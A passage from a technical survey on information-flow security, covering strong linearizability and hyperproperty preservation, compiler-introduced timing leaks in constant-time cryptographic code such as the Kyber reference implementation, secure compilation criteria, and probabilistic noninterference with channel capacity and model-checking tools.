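The proof considered only finite traces. Derrick, Doherty and colleagues (2021) showed that a forward simulation is not enough for infinite runs. In their counterexample, two threads each add a number to a shared counter once. Each loads the current value, then tries to store the sum, and must start again if the other has interfered. In the implementation they chose, even a load by the other thread counts as interference. A scheduler can make both threads retry forever by having each one load just before the other tries to store.

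With an atomic counter, both additions finish under every scheduler. A forward simulation still exists because the atomic counter can match each failed attempt with zero steps. The requirement that fails is an ordinary liveness property, so the problem extends beyond secrecy.

Derrick and colleagues added a progress condition. The prover must find a measure of the implementation's state that falls whenever the specification takes no step in response, and that cannot fall forever. They proved that a forward simulation with this condition implies strong refinement for infinite runs too. Dongol, Schellhorn and Wehrheim (2022), in *Weak Progressive Forward Simulation is Necessary and Sufficient for Strong Observational Refinement*, found the condition stricter than necessary, because some specifications also allow an operation to run forever. Their weaker version does not require the measure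 to fall at points where the specification could continue forever without a call or return. They proved this version equivalent to strong refinement, but noted that the link to strong linearizability relied on the old theorem and needs to be re-examined.

### Specifications that are not atomic

Strongly linearizable objects can be hard to build. *Impossibility Results for Strong Linearizability* (Attiya, 2025) gives a short proof that common processor instructions such as read, write, swap and test-and-set are not enough to build a strongly linearizable, lock-free queue shared by four or more threads. In a lock-free queue, some operation always eventually finishes. Suppose that three threads each add a different value and a fourth then removes one. Once any of the additions has finished, strong linearizability already determines which value the fourth thread will get. The threads must therefore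 agree by then on which value is first, and these instructions cannot guarantee that in a lock-free queue. They are enough for a queue that is merely linearizable, and compare-and-swap, a slower instruction, is enough for a strongly linearizable one.

The alternative is to keep the object and prove that it strongly refines a less ideal specification. Attiya and Enea report that the array stack strongly refines a specification that stores values in a partial order, where values from overlapping pushes have no fixed order. The three-thread program must also leak with that specification, because otherwise strong refinement would rule out the leak in the array stack.

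*Hyperproperty-Preserving Register Specifications (Extended Version)* (Lahav and Shoham, 2024) provides such specifications for registers, which are shared variables that threads read and write. In one of its programs, a thread writes 1, then writes 2, then tosses a coin that gives 1 or 2, while another thread reads the register once. If the register is atomic, the value read matches the coin at most half the time, whatever the scheduler does.

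An adversary who controls message delivery can guarantee the match with ABD, an algorithm that keeps copies of a register on several machines. A reader asks every machine for its value, waits for replies from a majority, and uses the most recent value among them. The adversary can hold back enough replies to keep both 1 and 2 possible, wait for the coin flip, and then deliver the replies that make the result match.

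ABD does satisfy a weaker condition that Lahav and Shoham call decisive linearizability. As a run continues, new operations may enter the middle of the sequence, but two operations already in it never change places. Lahav and Shoham give a simple shared-memory register that has a forward simulation from every decisively linearizable register, so programmers can use it to analyze their programs without reasoning about ABD's messages.

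Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Forward Simulation-Based Hierarchy of Linearizable Concurrent Objects*, extend the approach to all linearizable objects. For each suitable ideal object, such as a queue or a stack, they construct a universal object that may choose a new sequence whenever an operation takes effect, as long as it keeps the results already settled. An object is linearizable exactly when it has a forward simulation to the universal one. By Attiya and Enea's theorem, a program that satisfies a hyperproperty of finite runs with the universal object therefore also satisfies it with every linearizable implementation.

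Wang and colleagues also compared two published queues in Isabelle. There is a forward simulation from the Herlihy–Wing queue to the time-stamped queue, but none in the other direction. For finite runs, replacing the time-stamped queue with the Herlihy–Wing queue therefore preserves every hyperproperty of every program, while the opposite replacement breaks at least one hyperproperty of some program. Both queues are linearizable, so the usual correctness standard does not distinguish them.

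### Who can see the secret

Attiya and Enea call the requirement in their stack example noninterference, but it is weaker than that because it only forbids a scheduler from making `low1` or `low2` always equal to `high`. With the atomic stack, a scheduler can delay both pops until thread 3 has read the secret. At that point, 2 is on top of the stack and 1 is just below it. If `high` is 0, the scheduler lets thread 1 pop first, and `low1` becomes 2. If `high` is 1, the scheduler lets thread 2 pop first, and `low1` becomes 1. Anyone who knows the code can then work out the secret from `low1`.

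| | Scheduler sees `high` | Scheduler cannot see `high` |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic stack | `low1` can reveal `high` in code, but cannot always equal it | `low1` and `low2` do not depend on `high` |
| Array stack | `low1` can always equal `high` | `low1` and `low2` do not depend on `high` |

No thread uses `high` after reading it, so a scheduler without access to it makes the same decisions for both values, and the pops return the same results. Whether this program satisfies full noninterference therefore depends on the scheduler's access to `high`. Strong refinement guarantees only that an implementation gives the scheduler no new ways to leak it.

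Lowe had built a similar distinction into his model in 2004. He compares two processes in which the high user may act and a low event may or may not become available. In the first, the free choice of whether the low event becomes available comes first, and the high user's action does not affect it. The second, his counterpart of the toy program, has separate choices for when the high user has acted and when he has not, and an implementer can settle them differently. Lowe considers only the first process secure, but the standard CSP models treat the two as identical.

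His model labels each choice, and an imaginary demon settles the choices according to a fixed order of preference among the labels. A choice unaffected by the high user's action keeps its label, so the demon must settle it the same way before and after the action. A process is secure if, whatever the demon's preferences, no high action changes what the low user can do.

Lowe's definition still suffers from the refinement paradox. In his counterexample, a timeout determines at the start which of two low events will follow, but a refinement lets the high user make that choice later. He noticed that the refinement passes through a state with no counterpart in the specification, and suggested that a stricter definition of refinement, based on simulation, might exclude such cases. Attiya and Enea's theorem later confirmed that simulation is useful for shared objects, though in a different model.

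A free choice is harmless when whoever makes it cannot see the secret or anything that depends on it. A set of traces does not record this, so the model must also specify who makes each choice and what they can see. If an implementer makes the choice, the model must specify what the finished code can read. The programmer who writes the copier need not know the secret bit, because the program reads it when it runs. If the high user can influence a choice, the model must also allow for strategies that respond to earlier outputs, which the section on probabilistic noninterference covers.

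Hiding the secret variable from a scheduler may not be enough, because the secret can also affect timing and so change the order in which threads run, as in Zdancewic and Myers's cache example. seL4 prevents this between partitions by running them on a fixed schedule.

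## Cryptographic code that a correct compiler makes insecure

Programming languages also leave timing unspecified. The C standard determines what a program computes, but not how long the computation takes or which memory addresses it reads. A compiler can therefore correctly translate source code that takes the same time for every key into machine code whose running time depends on the key.

*Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (Abate, Blanco and colleagues, 2018) formulates the usual test of a compiler's correctness, which is that the compiled program refines the source program. Refinement preserves observational determinism only for what the traces record, which is inputs and outputs but not time. If traces included time, a C program would resemble the toy program that may print either bit, because it would allow any running time with any key and leave the choice to the compiler.

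### Constant-time programming

An attacker whose code runs on the same processor can often learn which way a program branched and which memory it read, because both affect shared components such as the cache. Cryptographers therefore use constant-time programming, which forbids branches and memory addresses that depend on secrets. Geimer and Maurice (2025) note in *Fun with flags* that it sometimes also forbids instructions whose speed depends on the numbers they process. The running time may still vary with public data, such as the length of a message.

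Blazy (2022), in *Semantic preservation of constant-time policies during compilation*, defines the requirement as a relation between two runs:

φ(σ₁, σ₂) ⇒ ℓ₁ = ℓ₂

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the starting states, φ means they agree on all public values, and ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ list each run's branch outcomes and memory accesses. The formula expresses observational determinism for an observer who sees these events, so it is a 2-safety requirement.

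Programmers usually meet the requirement by replacing branches with arithmetic. To select a when the secret bit s is 1 and b when it is 0, they write:

```
mask = -s;
result = (mask & a) | (~mask & b);
```

In binary, −1 is all ones and 0 is all zeros, so the mask keeps one value and erases the other. The processor executes the same instructions whichever value the mask keeps.

A correct optimization can introduce a side channel. *Provably secure compilation of side-channel countermeasures* (Laporte, 2018) gives the example of a function that shifts a letter 13 places along the alphabet. The source code calculates the new letter, while the optimized code looks it up in a table of 26 letters. Both return the same result, but an attacker who sees which table address the optimized code reads can work out the letter.

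### Kyber's secret message bits

Kyber is a key-exchange scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and its standardized form is ML-KEM. In June 2024 Purnal (2024), of the security company PQShield, reported a *Compiler-introduced timing leak in Kyber reference implementation*. The leak was in `poly_frommsg`, a function that expands a secret 256-bit message into 256 numbers. Each number is 1665 if the corresponding bit is 1, and 0 otherwise. In simplified form, the function repeats these two lines for every bit:

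```
mask = -(int16_t)((msg[i] >> j) & 1);
r[8*i+j] = mask & 1665;
```

The code extracts bit j of byte i, turns it into a mask and applies the mask to 1665. It contains no branch on the message. But for x86 processors, the Clang compiler with the option `-O1` produces machine code whose central instructions are:

```
       xor  edx, edx      ; set the result to 0
       bt   r8d, ecx      ; test the secret bit
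       jae  store         ; if it is 0, skip the next line
       mov  edx, 1665
store: ...
```

According to PQShield, Clang infers that the mask must be all zeros or all ones, so the result must be 0 or 1665. It then emits a branch because its rules of thumb predict that this will be fastest. A version with an explicit `if` compiles to the same instructions.

Purnal found the branch in code compiled by Clang 15 to 18 with several common options, including `-Os`, which makes programs smaller. With plain `-O2` or `-O3`, the compiled file contained both the branch and a safe version that handles several bits at once, and the processor appeared to run the safe one.

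Decapsulation, the step in which the recipient recovers the shared key, takes more than 100,000 processor cycles and calls `poly_frommsg` only once. Even so, Purnal's demonstration recovered an ML-KEM 512 secret key in less than ten minutes on a laptop by timing whole decapsulations. The timings let an attacker test whether a chosen ciphertext decrypts to a guessed message, and enough of these tests reveal the key.

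The Kyber team moved the selection into a separate file so that Clang could no longer infer that the condition was always 0 or 1. In the discussion of Purnal's report, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein objected that link-time optimization, which works across files, could undo this fix. He suggested combining the secret with a variable that is always 0 but that the compiler must assume may change. When another developer proposed a faster variant, Bernstein worked out how a compiler could turn that into a branch too.

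Assembly language leaves the compiler nothing to optimize, and Bernstein considers it the most convincing defense. He also argues that proving code correct is easier in assembly than in C. But programmers who use assembly have to write and check new code for each type of processor.

### How often compilers break the code

In the largest study, *Breaking Bad* (2024), Schneider, Lain and colleagues compiled eight cryptographic libraries with nine versions of GCC and 14 of LLVM, the framework on which Clang is built. They covered six processor architectures and seven optimization levels. For each cryptographic function, they recorded eight runs in an emulator, varying the key and fixing all other randomness, so any difference in branches or memory addresses had to come from the key.

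Of the 5,716 program files that compiled successfully, 429 (7.5%) contained a branch that depended on a secret, and 368 (6.4%) contained a memory access that did. The leaks affected five of the eight libraries. These percentages don't estimate the share of deployed software that leaks, because the sample includes old compilers and rare processors, and the common 64-bit x86 and Arm processors had fewer problems. The counts may include some leaks already present in the source code, because Schneider and colleagues excluded those using a hand-compiled list that may be incomplete. Eight runs can also miss a leak that only unusual keys trigger.

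One of the affected libraries, HACL*, has a proof that its source code is free of such leaks. For some 32-bit Arm processors, LLVM replaced one of HACL*'s masked selections with a load from one of two addresses. In another library, Botan, GCC replaced the addition of a carry bit with a branch that skips the addition when the carry is 0. GCC did this for two architectures even with optimization off.

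Geimer and Maurice traced the leaks to particular optimizations. LLVM first replaces the mask arithmetic with an internal "select" instruction. This is safe if the select becomes a conditional move, a machine instruction that chooses a value without branching. But in the RSA code of the BearSSL library, three later optimizations can each turn the select into a branch. When Geimer and Maurice disabled one, the next introduced the leak instead.

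Disabling all three optimizations removed every leak that LLVM had added to the constant-time code in Geimer and Maurice's tests. It slowed BearSSL by 3.3% on average and another library, MbedTLS, by less than 1%. A different set of three options worked for GCC. Developers can use these options immediately, but the researchers searched by hand and cannot rule out that other optimizations cause leaks.

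### A selection that the optimizer must leave alone

In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits asked LLVM's developers to add a constant-time selection operation. The company's *Constant-Time Coding Support* shows that the development version of Clang at the time still compiled the simplified Kyber code to a branch. With the new operation, a programmer writes `__builtin_ct_select(condition, a, b)`, and the compiler translates it into a conditional move or into mask arithmetic that later optimizations are not allowed to change.

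Some LLVM developers replied that protecting one operation is not enough, because the compiler may still branch on the selected value afterwards. They wanted a special type for secret data that permits only safe operations. Trail of Bits considered this too large a change to the C language and left it to programmers to avoid unsafe operations. One participant defended the smaller change, saying that cryptographers already cope with all of these problems and would be happy to see 99% of them solved.

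By December 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich had found that the operation stayed constant-time at every optimization level they tested, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025). The code was still under review in May 2026, when Alexandre (2026) submitted a revision of *Native ct.select support for ARM64*. Neither LLVM's release notes for version 23.1 nor its draft notes for version 24 list the operation among the changes to the compiler's internal language. Geimer and Maurice report that similar requests to GCC's developers have also been unsuccessful.

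### Compiling against attacker code

A cryptographic library also shares memory with the browser or server that uses it. If attackers take control of that program, their machine code may read variables that the source language keeps private. Abate and colleagues therefore study what a compiler must guarantee when an attacker can link any code to the compiled library.

A partial program P robustly satisfies a hyperproperty H if P satisfies H whatever code is linked to it. A compiler robustly preserves H if, whenever P robustly satisfies H against attackers who write in the source language, the compiled program P↓ does so against attackers who write machine code. For each class of hyperproperties, Abate and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a condition on attackers alone:

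| Hyperproperties to preserve | For every machine-level attacker, there must be | May the compiler remove traces? |
|---|---|---|
| All | one source-level attacker who produces exactly the same set of traces with P | no |
| Subset closed | one source-level attacker who produces at least those traces with P | yes |
| Hypersafety | for each finite set of unfinished traces, a source-level attacker who produces at least those with P | yes |

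The criterion for preserving all hyperproperties is very strict. Suppose a compiler translates the toy program that may print either bit into one that always prints zero, and no linked code can affect the output. The result is secure, but the compiler fails the criterion because it has removed two traces. For the same reason, a compiler that meets the criterion cannot replace a nondeterministic scheduler with a deterministic one.

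The criterion for hypersafety allows both changes. It also allows the compiler to produce the copier, because the original program did not satisfy observational determinism and the compiler therefore did not have to preserve it. This criterion is easier to prove because the source-level attacker has to reproduce only a finite set of unfinished runs, and the attacker can be different for each set.

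A compiler that preserves only hyperliveness has to meet the strictest criterion anyway:

1. Suppose that P↓ and some attacker together produce the set of traces B, which no source-level attacker can produce with P.
2. Let H be the requirement that the set of traces differ from B. P robustly satisfies H, but P↓ does not.
3. H is hyperliveness, because any finite set of unfinished traces can grow into some set other than B.
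4. A compiler that preserves hyperliveness therefore rules out the situation in step 1, so every machine-level attacker has an exact source-level counterpart.

A compiler can preserve every trace property and still leak secrets. Abate and colleagues construct one that makes private variables readable. It preserves trace properties because a source-level attacker could reproduce the leak in any single run by guessing the secret. Comparing two runs with different secrets reveals the leak, because one fixed guess cannot be right in both.

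They also prove that a simple translation between two small languages can meet even their strongest criteria, which cover relations between several programs. However, their framework assumes that source and compiled programs have the same kinds of events in their traces. Constant-time compilation needs a different theorem, because a compiler changes the branches and addresses.

### Compilers with a proof

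CompCert is a C compiler with a computer-checked proof that it preserves program results. *Formal Verification of a Constant-Time Preserving C Compiler* (Barthe, Blazy and colleagues, 2020) adds leakage to the definitions of CompCert's intermediate languages and proves that a modified version of the compiler preserves constant time. Under the theorem, if any two source runs with the same public values have the same leakage, then so do the two corresponding compiled runs. The compiled leakage need not match the source leakage, so the compiler can still remove or rearrange code.

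*Formalization of security* reports a similar proof for the compiler of Jasmin, a language designed for cryptography. It also finds that existing verified compilers already mostly preserve constant time. Geimer and Maurice note that developers rarely use such compilers because they support fewer processors and produce slower code than GCC or LLVM.

The CompCert proof assumes deterministic languages. Real C leaves some choices open, such as where in memory to put a variable, and a compiler could in principle base the address on a secret. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025) handles this by including in each program's specification which inputs may influence which choices. Its verified compiler preserves those specifications down to machine code.

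### Assumptions about the processor

The criteria of Abate and colleagues place no conditions on a processor's timing, because their traces do not record it. The CompCert proof assumes that only branch outcomes and memory accesses leak. This assumption fails on processors where multiplication or division takes longer for some numbers than for others. Recent Arm and Intel processors have modes, called DIT and DOIT respectively, that make the timing of certain instructions independent of the data. Trail of Bits' selection operation does not turn these modes on, and some processors lack them.

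Processors also execute instructions speculatively, before determining which way a branch will go. Spectre attacks exploit this to leak data through code that a normal run would never reach. *Preservation of Speculative Constant-Time by Compilation* (Arranz Olmos, Barthe and colleagues, 2025) defines a stronger requirement that covers speculation and proves that a small compiler modeled on parts of the Jasmin compiler preserves it. The proof does not cover the full Jasmin compiler.

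On some hardware, a program may leak a secret that it never accesses. In the discussion of Trail of Bits' proposal, one contributor described prefetchers in Apple processors that treat values in memory as possible addresses and load data from them in advance. They can do this with a secret stored close to public data that the program reads.

*FreeSBee* (2026), a compilation pipeline for removing timing leaks, uses a static analyzer to check the machine code against a timing model and a statistical test to compare running times on real hardware. Measurement can reveal effects that the model omits. But the test, Welch's t-test, compares averages, so it could miss a secret that changes the spread of running times but not their mean.

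## A program that tosses a coin: probabilistic noninterference

Suppose a program holds a secret bit h, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. With probability q it prints h. Otherwise it tosses a fair coin and prints the result. As long as q is below 1, either output is possible with either secret, so the program satisfies generalized noninterference. It also correctly implements the toy program that may print either bit, and it keeps all four of that program's traces. A developer who rechecked the policy after every refinement step would find no violation.

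Yet the output equals the secret with probability q + (1 − q)/2, which is 95% when q is 0.9. To express the leak in bits, one can use entropy, which measures how uncertain an outcome is:

1. Before the run, each value of h has probability ½, so the observer's uncertainty is 1 bit.
2. After the run, h equals the printed bit with probability 0.95 and differs from it with probability 0.05.
3. The remaining uncertainty is −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or about 0.070 + 0.216 = 0.286 bits.
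4. The output has therefore revealed about 1 − 0.286 = 0.71 bits.

| q | Output equals the secret | Bits revealed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1/3 | 67% | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.71 |
| 0.98 | 99% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 |

The row for q = 1/3 also describes Clarkson and Schneider's program that may print 0, 1 or h, if the program picks each option with equal probability. The three racing threads of Zdancewic and Myers behave the same way under a scheduler that picks uniformly at random among the threads still waiting to run.

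### Equal probabilities for every secret

Probabilistic noninterference requires that the secret make no difference to these probabilities. In Clarkson and Schneider's version, any two initial states s₁ and s₂ and any finite low view t must satisfy

low(s₁) = low(s₂) ⇒ Pr(t | s₁) = Pr(t | s₂)

Here Pr(t | s) is the probability that the low observer sees t when a run starts in s. The program above prints 1 with probability (1 − q)/2 if h is 0 and (1 + q)/2 if h is 1. These are equal only when q is 0, so the program satisfies probabilistic noninterference only if it never uses its secret.

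The idea comes from James Gray, the colleague whom McLean thanked for pointing out that such policies are not sets of traces. Gray (1992) developed a general model of probabilistic computer systems and defined secure information flow in it. His original condition is stronger than the formula above, as Carelli and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Disintegration Temporal Logic for Probabilistic Hyperproperties*, point out. It applies at every step of a run:

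Pr(o | H, L, O) = Pr(o | L, O)

H and L are the high and low inputs so far, O is the low output so far, and o is the next low output. Learning H must not help someone who already knows L and O to predict o.

The two versions differ for systems that receive secrets while they run. Suppose a program always starts in the same state, then repeatedly receives a new secret bit, chosen by a fair coin toss, and prints it. The program passes the weaker version because there is no second initial state to compare. It fails Gray's condition because the next output has probability ½ given the earlier outputs but is certain given the secret input.

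### Why a coin has no other refinement

McIver and Morgan used probability to explain which choices an implementer may remove. In their model, a program maps each starting state to a set of probability distributions over final states. If the program leaves a choice open, the set has several members, and refinement may remove some of them.

A fair coin corresponds to a set with one member, the distribution that gives 0 and 1 probability ½ each. An implementation must keep at least one distribution, so the only refinement of a fair coin is a fair coin. A free choice between 0 and 1 corresponds to the set of all distributions on the two values. An implementer may keep "always 0", "always 1" or any biased coin, and may keep a different one for each value of h. The program with q = 0.9 is one such refinement of the program that may print either bit.

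A fair coin toss guarantees that the variable is set to 0 with probability at least ½, so a program that always sets it to 1 violates that guarantee. A free choice gives no such guarantee for either value.

A coin toss can also distinguish two specifications that the usual models treat as identical: "always set l to 0, or always set l to 1" and "always set l to either 0 or 1". If a fair coin determines h before the program runs, l equals h with probability exactly ½ under the first specification. Under the second, the probability can be anything from 0 to 1, because the implementation may read h.

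### Five one-line programs

McIver and Morgan define the channel capacity of a program as the largest possible drop in the observer's uncertainty about h:

capacity = max [H(h | l) before − H(h | l) after]

H(h | l) is the average entropy of h for someone who can see l. The maximum is taken over every distribution of the starting values and every way of resolving the program's free choices. A program is secure if its capacity is 0. In the table, |H| and |L| are the numbers of values that h and l can take.

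| Program | Capacity in bits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| l := h | log₂ \|H\| | l shows the whole secret |
| h := l | log₂ \|H\| | h now has a value the observer can see |
| h := (h + 1) mod \|H\| | 0 | adding 1 only rearranges the possible values |
| l := h mod 2 | 1 | l shows whether h is odd |
| choose l freely | the smaller of log₂ \|H\| and log₂ \|L\| | the choice may depend on h |

The last program never mentions h, but an adversary who resolves its nondeterministic choice can read h. If l has at least as many values as h, the adversary can encode the whole secret in l. If l has fewer, the adversary can divide the secrets into |L| groups, one for each value of l, and use l to identify the group that contains h. An 8-bit secret can leak 8 bits through a 16-bit variable but only 1 bit through a 1-bit variable. If a uniform random draw replaces the nondeterministic choice, the capacity falls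 to 0.

The capacity of h := l is high because the measure, like the shadow, protects the current value of h rather than its initial value.

Capacities are hard to calculate for realistic programs. For programs without coins, McIver and Morgan proved that checking one starting distribution is enough to decide whether the capacity is 0. If h is uniformly random before the program runs, the capacity is 0 exactly when h is still uniformly random afterwards to someone who sees l.

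They apply the theory to a file store shared by high and low users. A low user asks to create a file, and the system refuses if a high file already has that name. Suppose no low file has that name, and a high file with that name is as likely to exist as not. The reply then reveals whether the high file exists, so the operation leaks one bit. The operations for reading and writing low files don't use the high files, and both are secure.

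### Programs that mix coins and free choice

A fully probabilistic program, which has no free choices, avoids the refinement paradox because its only refinement is itself. A specification with both coin tosses and free choices represents the set of all fully probabilistic programs that can result from settling those choices. As in Clarkson and Schneider's repair, refinement only removes programs from this set, so it preserves secrecy if every program in the set satisfies probabilistic noninterference.

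Whether every program that meets a specification is secure depends on what the person or mechanism making the choices it leaves open can see. Suppose a specification permits any coin that shows 0 with a probability between 0.59 and 0.61. If a manufacturer picks one coin in advance, the program that prints its tosses is secure. If the program can pick a coin after reading the secret h, it may use a different bias for each value of h, so the specification doesn't guarantee security.

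*Abstractions of non-interference security*, by Hoang, McIver and colleagues, compares Morgan's shadow model with a later, more general model that includes probabilities. McIver and Morgan's earlier probabilistic model has an outer distribution over l and, for each value of l, an inner distribution over h. If two independent fair coins set h and l, each inner distribution is even. After the command l := h, each inner distribution assigns probability 1 to a single value of h.

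### A high user who answers what the program shows

The definitions so far treat secrets as data, but a high user can also deliberately leak information to a low user. Wittbold and Johnson devised the following program, which seems to protect the input y by combining it with an unpredictable bit x. H is the high user's channel, and L is the low user's.

```
while (true) {
    choose x from {0, 1};
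    output x to H;
    input y from H;
    output x xor y to L;
}
```

The value of y could have been 0 or 1 whatever appears on L. But the high user sees x before choosing y. To send a bit z, she enters z xor x, and the program outputs x xor (z xor x), which equals z. The low user learns z without learning y, and the program never stores z.

In *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*, O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong therefore protect the high user's strategy, the rule by which she chooses each input from everything that has happened on her channel. Their version of probabilistic noninterference requires that, for any fixed low strategy, each low view has the same probability whatever strategy the high user follows.

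If x comes from a fair coin, the program above still fails, because the strategy for sending 0 puts only zeros on L and the strategy for sending 1 puts only ones there. Without the line that outputs x to H, the program passes, since x xor y is then equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the high user enters. Removing that line would not be enough if x were a free choice, because someone who knew how x was chosen could decode y.

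O'Neill and colleagues resolve free choices with lists of zeros and ones fixed before the program starts. At each free choice, the program takes the next entry from a list. Using one list for the whole program could leak the secret. Suppose a program makes an irrelevant choice only if its secret is 0, and then chooses freely which bit to show on L. If the list begins 1, 0, the program outputs 0 when the secret is 0, because the irrelevant choice has used up the 1, and outputs 1 when the secret is 1. O'Neill and colleagues therefore require separate lists for high and low choices, and recommend separate streams of pseudorandom numbers in practice.

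O'Neill and colleagues represent a program's free choices as a list written in advance, which cannot depend on a secret that arrives later. A program that reads a secret and then freely prints 0 or 1 therefore passes their test, although its capacity in McIver and Morgan's sense is 1 bit. They acknowledge that their lists represent choices made at compile time and omit those that depend on variables at run time. Their guarantee permits harmless visible choices, but it does not cover a developer who implements the free choice as "print the secret".

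No algorithm can correctly decide whether every program meets these conditions, because such an algorithm could also solve the halting problem. O'Neill and colleagues show that a standard type system, which labels variables high or low and restricts how data moves between them, accepts only programs that meet the conditions. It also rejects some secure programs. For example, it rejects the repaired program above because y is high and the output on L depends on y.

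### Confidentiality-preserving refinement

Many specifications permit some leakage, so a developer needs to know whether an implementation leaks more than its specification. In *Confidentiality-Preserving Refinement*, Heisel, Pfitzmann and Santen give each system a window, a channel that carries everything an adversary can observe. The specification's window contains what the adversary is allowed to learn, and the implementation's contains what the developer cannot hide.

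In their example, two people communicate over an untrusted network. The specification's window shows only the length of each message, while the implementation's shows the encrypted message. For any two runs r and s that look the same through the specification's window, and any view t through the implementation's window, the implementation must satisfy

Pr(t | r) = Pr(t | s)

where Pr(t | r) is the probability that the implementation shows t when it carries out r. For encryption, this means that any two messages of equal length must be equally likely to produce a given ciphertext. If exactly one key turns each message into each ciphertext, all keys must be equally likely.

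Heisel and colleagues' condition thus excludes the biased keys that Morgan's Encryption Lemma allows. For example, if a one-bit key is 0 with probability 0.95, its exclusive-or with a one-bit message equals the message 95% of the time, as in the program with q = 0.9.

Their refinement is transitive, so developers can work in several steps. They hoped that developers could also refine the parts of a system separately. *Confidentiality-Preserving Refinement is Compositional - Sometimes*, by Santen, Heisel and Pfitzmann, gives a counterexample. The specification of the communication service includes a side channel that always carries 0 to another component. The implementation sends the encryption key over that channel instead. The refinement permits this as a change of data format, because every key represents the abstract value 0.

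The service is still secure in isolation because its window does not show the side channel. But the other component displays whatever it receives. This adds only a 0 to the adversary's view in the specification, but it adds the key in the implementation. With the ciphertext and the key, the adversary can read the message.

Santen and colleagues then worked out what else a developer must prove. The proof covers every pair of specification runs that look the same even with the additional window, and every possible view t of the implementation through both windows. For each run in the pair, the developer adds up the probability of the implementation runs that match t in the old window but not in the new one. The two totals must be equal.

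In the counterexample, suppose t shows a ciphertext and the key that produces it from message m₁, and there are K equally likely keys. For m₁, no other key gives that ciphertext, so the total is 0. For another message m₂ of the same length, a different key gives it, so the total is 1/K. The totals differ, so the condition detects the leak. When the condition holds, the proof for the separate part also applies to the combined system.

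### Finite state spaces

Because Clarkson and Schneider's traces record the probability of every step, probabilistic noninterference is hypersafety for systems with finitely many states. If such a system violates the policy, some low view t has different probabilities from two initial states that look alike. Because the system has finitely many states, only finitely many finite traces from those two states produce t. Together these traces fix both probabilities, so no further behavior can make them equal. For the program with q = 0.9, the trace that prints 1 has probability 0.05 from h = 0 and 0.95 from h = 1, which proves the violation.

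With infinitely many states, a single step may have infinitely many outcomes, so the collection of traces needed to show a violation may be infinite. Any finite part of it leaves out some outcomes, and their probabilities could still cancel the difference observed so far. Gray's definition assumes finitely many states and is hypersafety. O'Neill and colleagues' definition allows variables to hold any integer, and Clarkson and Schneider classify it as neither hypersafety nor hyperliveness.

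As with perfect indistinguishability, hypersafety does not make ordinary refinement safe here, because removing traces from a probabilistic system may leave a set of traces that is not a probabilistic system. For example, if a developer takes the program that prints a fair coin toss and deletes the run that prints 1 when h is 0, the remaining run from h = 0 has probability ½, so the probabilities no longer add up to 1. Changing ½ to 1 would fix the sum, but it would also change the label on the trace, producing a trace that was not in the original system. The trace model thus leads to the same conclusion as McIver and Morgan's, that a coin's only refinement is itself.

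### Logics and tools

Logics for such policies go back to Gray and Syverson's *A Logical Approach to Multilevel Security of Probabilistic Systems*, which combines time, probability and knowledge in one formal language. Popescu and Hölzl's *Probabilistic Noninterference* (2014) formalizes in Isabelle several versions of the policy for concurrent programs. It assumes uniform scheduling and proves, for some versions, that secure pieces of code combine into secure programs.

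Automatic checking has been harder. HyperPCTL, a widely used logic for probabilistic hyperproperties, can compare the output distributions of different initial states, but it has no conditional probabilities, so it cannot express Gray's original policy. Carelli and Finkbeiner introduced a logic that can express it, which has a formula for the condition that, with probability 1, the next output always has the same probability given the history of h, l and o as given the history of l and o alone.

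No algorithm can check every formula of this logic. Carelli and Finkbeiner identified a fragment that allows equations between probabilities and comparisons with 1, and gave a polynomial-time algorithm for checking it. The fragment includes Gray's policy and perfect indistinguishability. The algorithm works on Markov chains, which are finite systems in which every step has a known probability.

Systems that also contain free choices are called Markov decision processes, and checking HyperPCTL on them is undecidable. *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2025) restricts the problem to comparing the probabilities of reaching certain states. On benchmarks that fit this restriction, its tool is orders of magnitude faster than more general ones.

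Gerlach and colleagues' main example is John von Neumann's method for getting a fair coin from a biased one. The method tosses the coin twice, takes the first result if the two differ, and starts again if they agree. If the bias is fixed, the result is exactly fair, because 0 then 1 is as likely as 1 then 0. They let a scheduler vary the probability of a 0 between 0.59 and 0.61 from toss to toss.

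The tool gives a reward of 1 for the result 0 and −1 for the result 1, and calculates the highest and lowest average reward any scheduler can achieve. It reports that the two results are not always equally likely, but that their probabilities never differ by more than 0.05. The worst case, which is easy to find by hand, is a scheduler that always uses 0.61 for the first toss of a pair and 0.59 for the second. The result is then 0 about 52.1% of the time, so the two probabilities differ by about 0.042.

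The same kind of formula can express secrecy for the toy program by requiring that, under every scheduler, a 1 is equally likely from h = 0 and from h = 1. Gerlach and colleagues prove that a scheduler with memory can act independently for different initial states. In this example, its choices can therefore depend on the secret, so any program with a visible free choice between 0 and 1 fails the requirement. This agrees with McIver and Morgan.

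Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs*, extend the method to events that must happen infinitely often and to several comparisons at once. In one example, processes in a ring pass tokens to their neighbors until only one token is left. If one process is faulty and keeps every token it gets, the system still passes the usual check that only one token is left. Comparing the probabilities that neighboring processes hold a token infinitely often reveals the fault.

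### Where the probabilities come from

All these results assume that the stated probabilities are correct. Often nobody knows how likely a network delay or a scheduling decision is. Clarkson and Schneider note that designers can then represent the unknown probabilities as free choice, but this brings back the refinement paradox. An interval such as 0.59 to 0.61 is a compromise that limits how much an adversary can gain from the remaining choice.

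Even a small remaining difference can matter if the program runs many times with the same secret. Suppose a scheduler that knows h uses von Neumann's method to produce 0 with probability 52.1% when h is 0 and 47.9% when h is 1. Each result reveals only about 0.001 bits, but an observer who guesses h from the majority of 1,600 results will be right about 95% of the time. Differential privacy, covered in a later section, gives rules for how such small differences add up.

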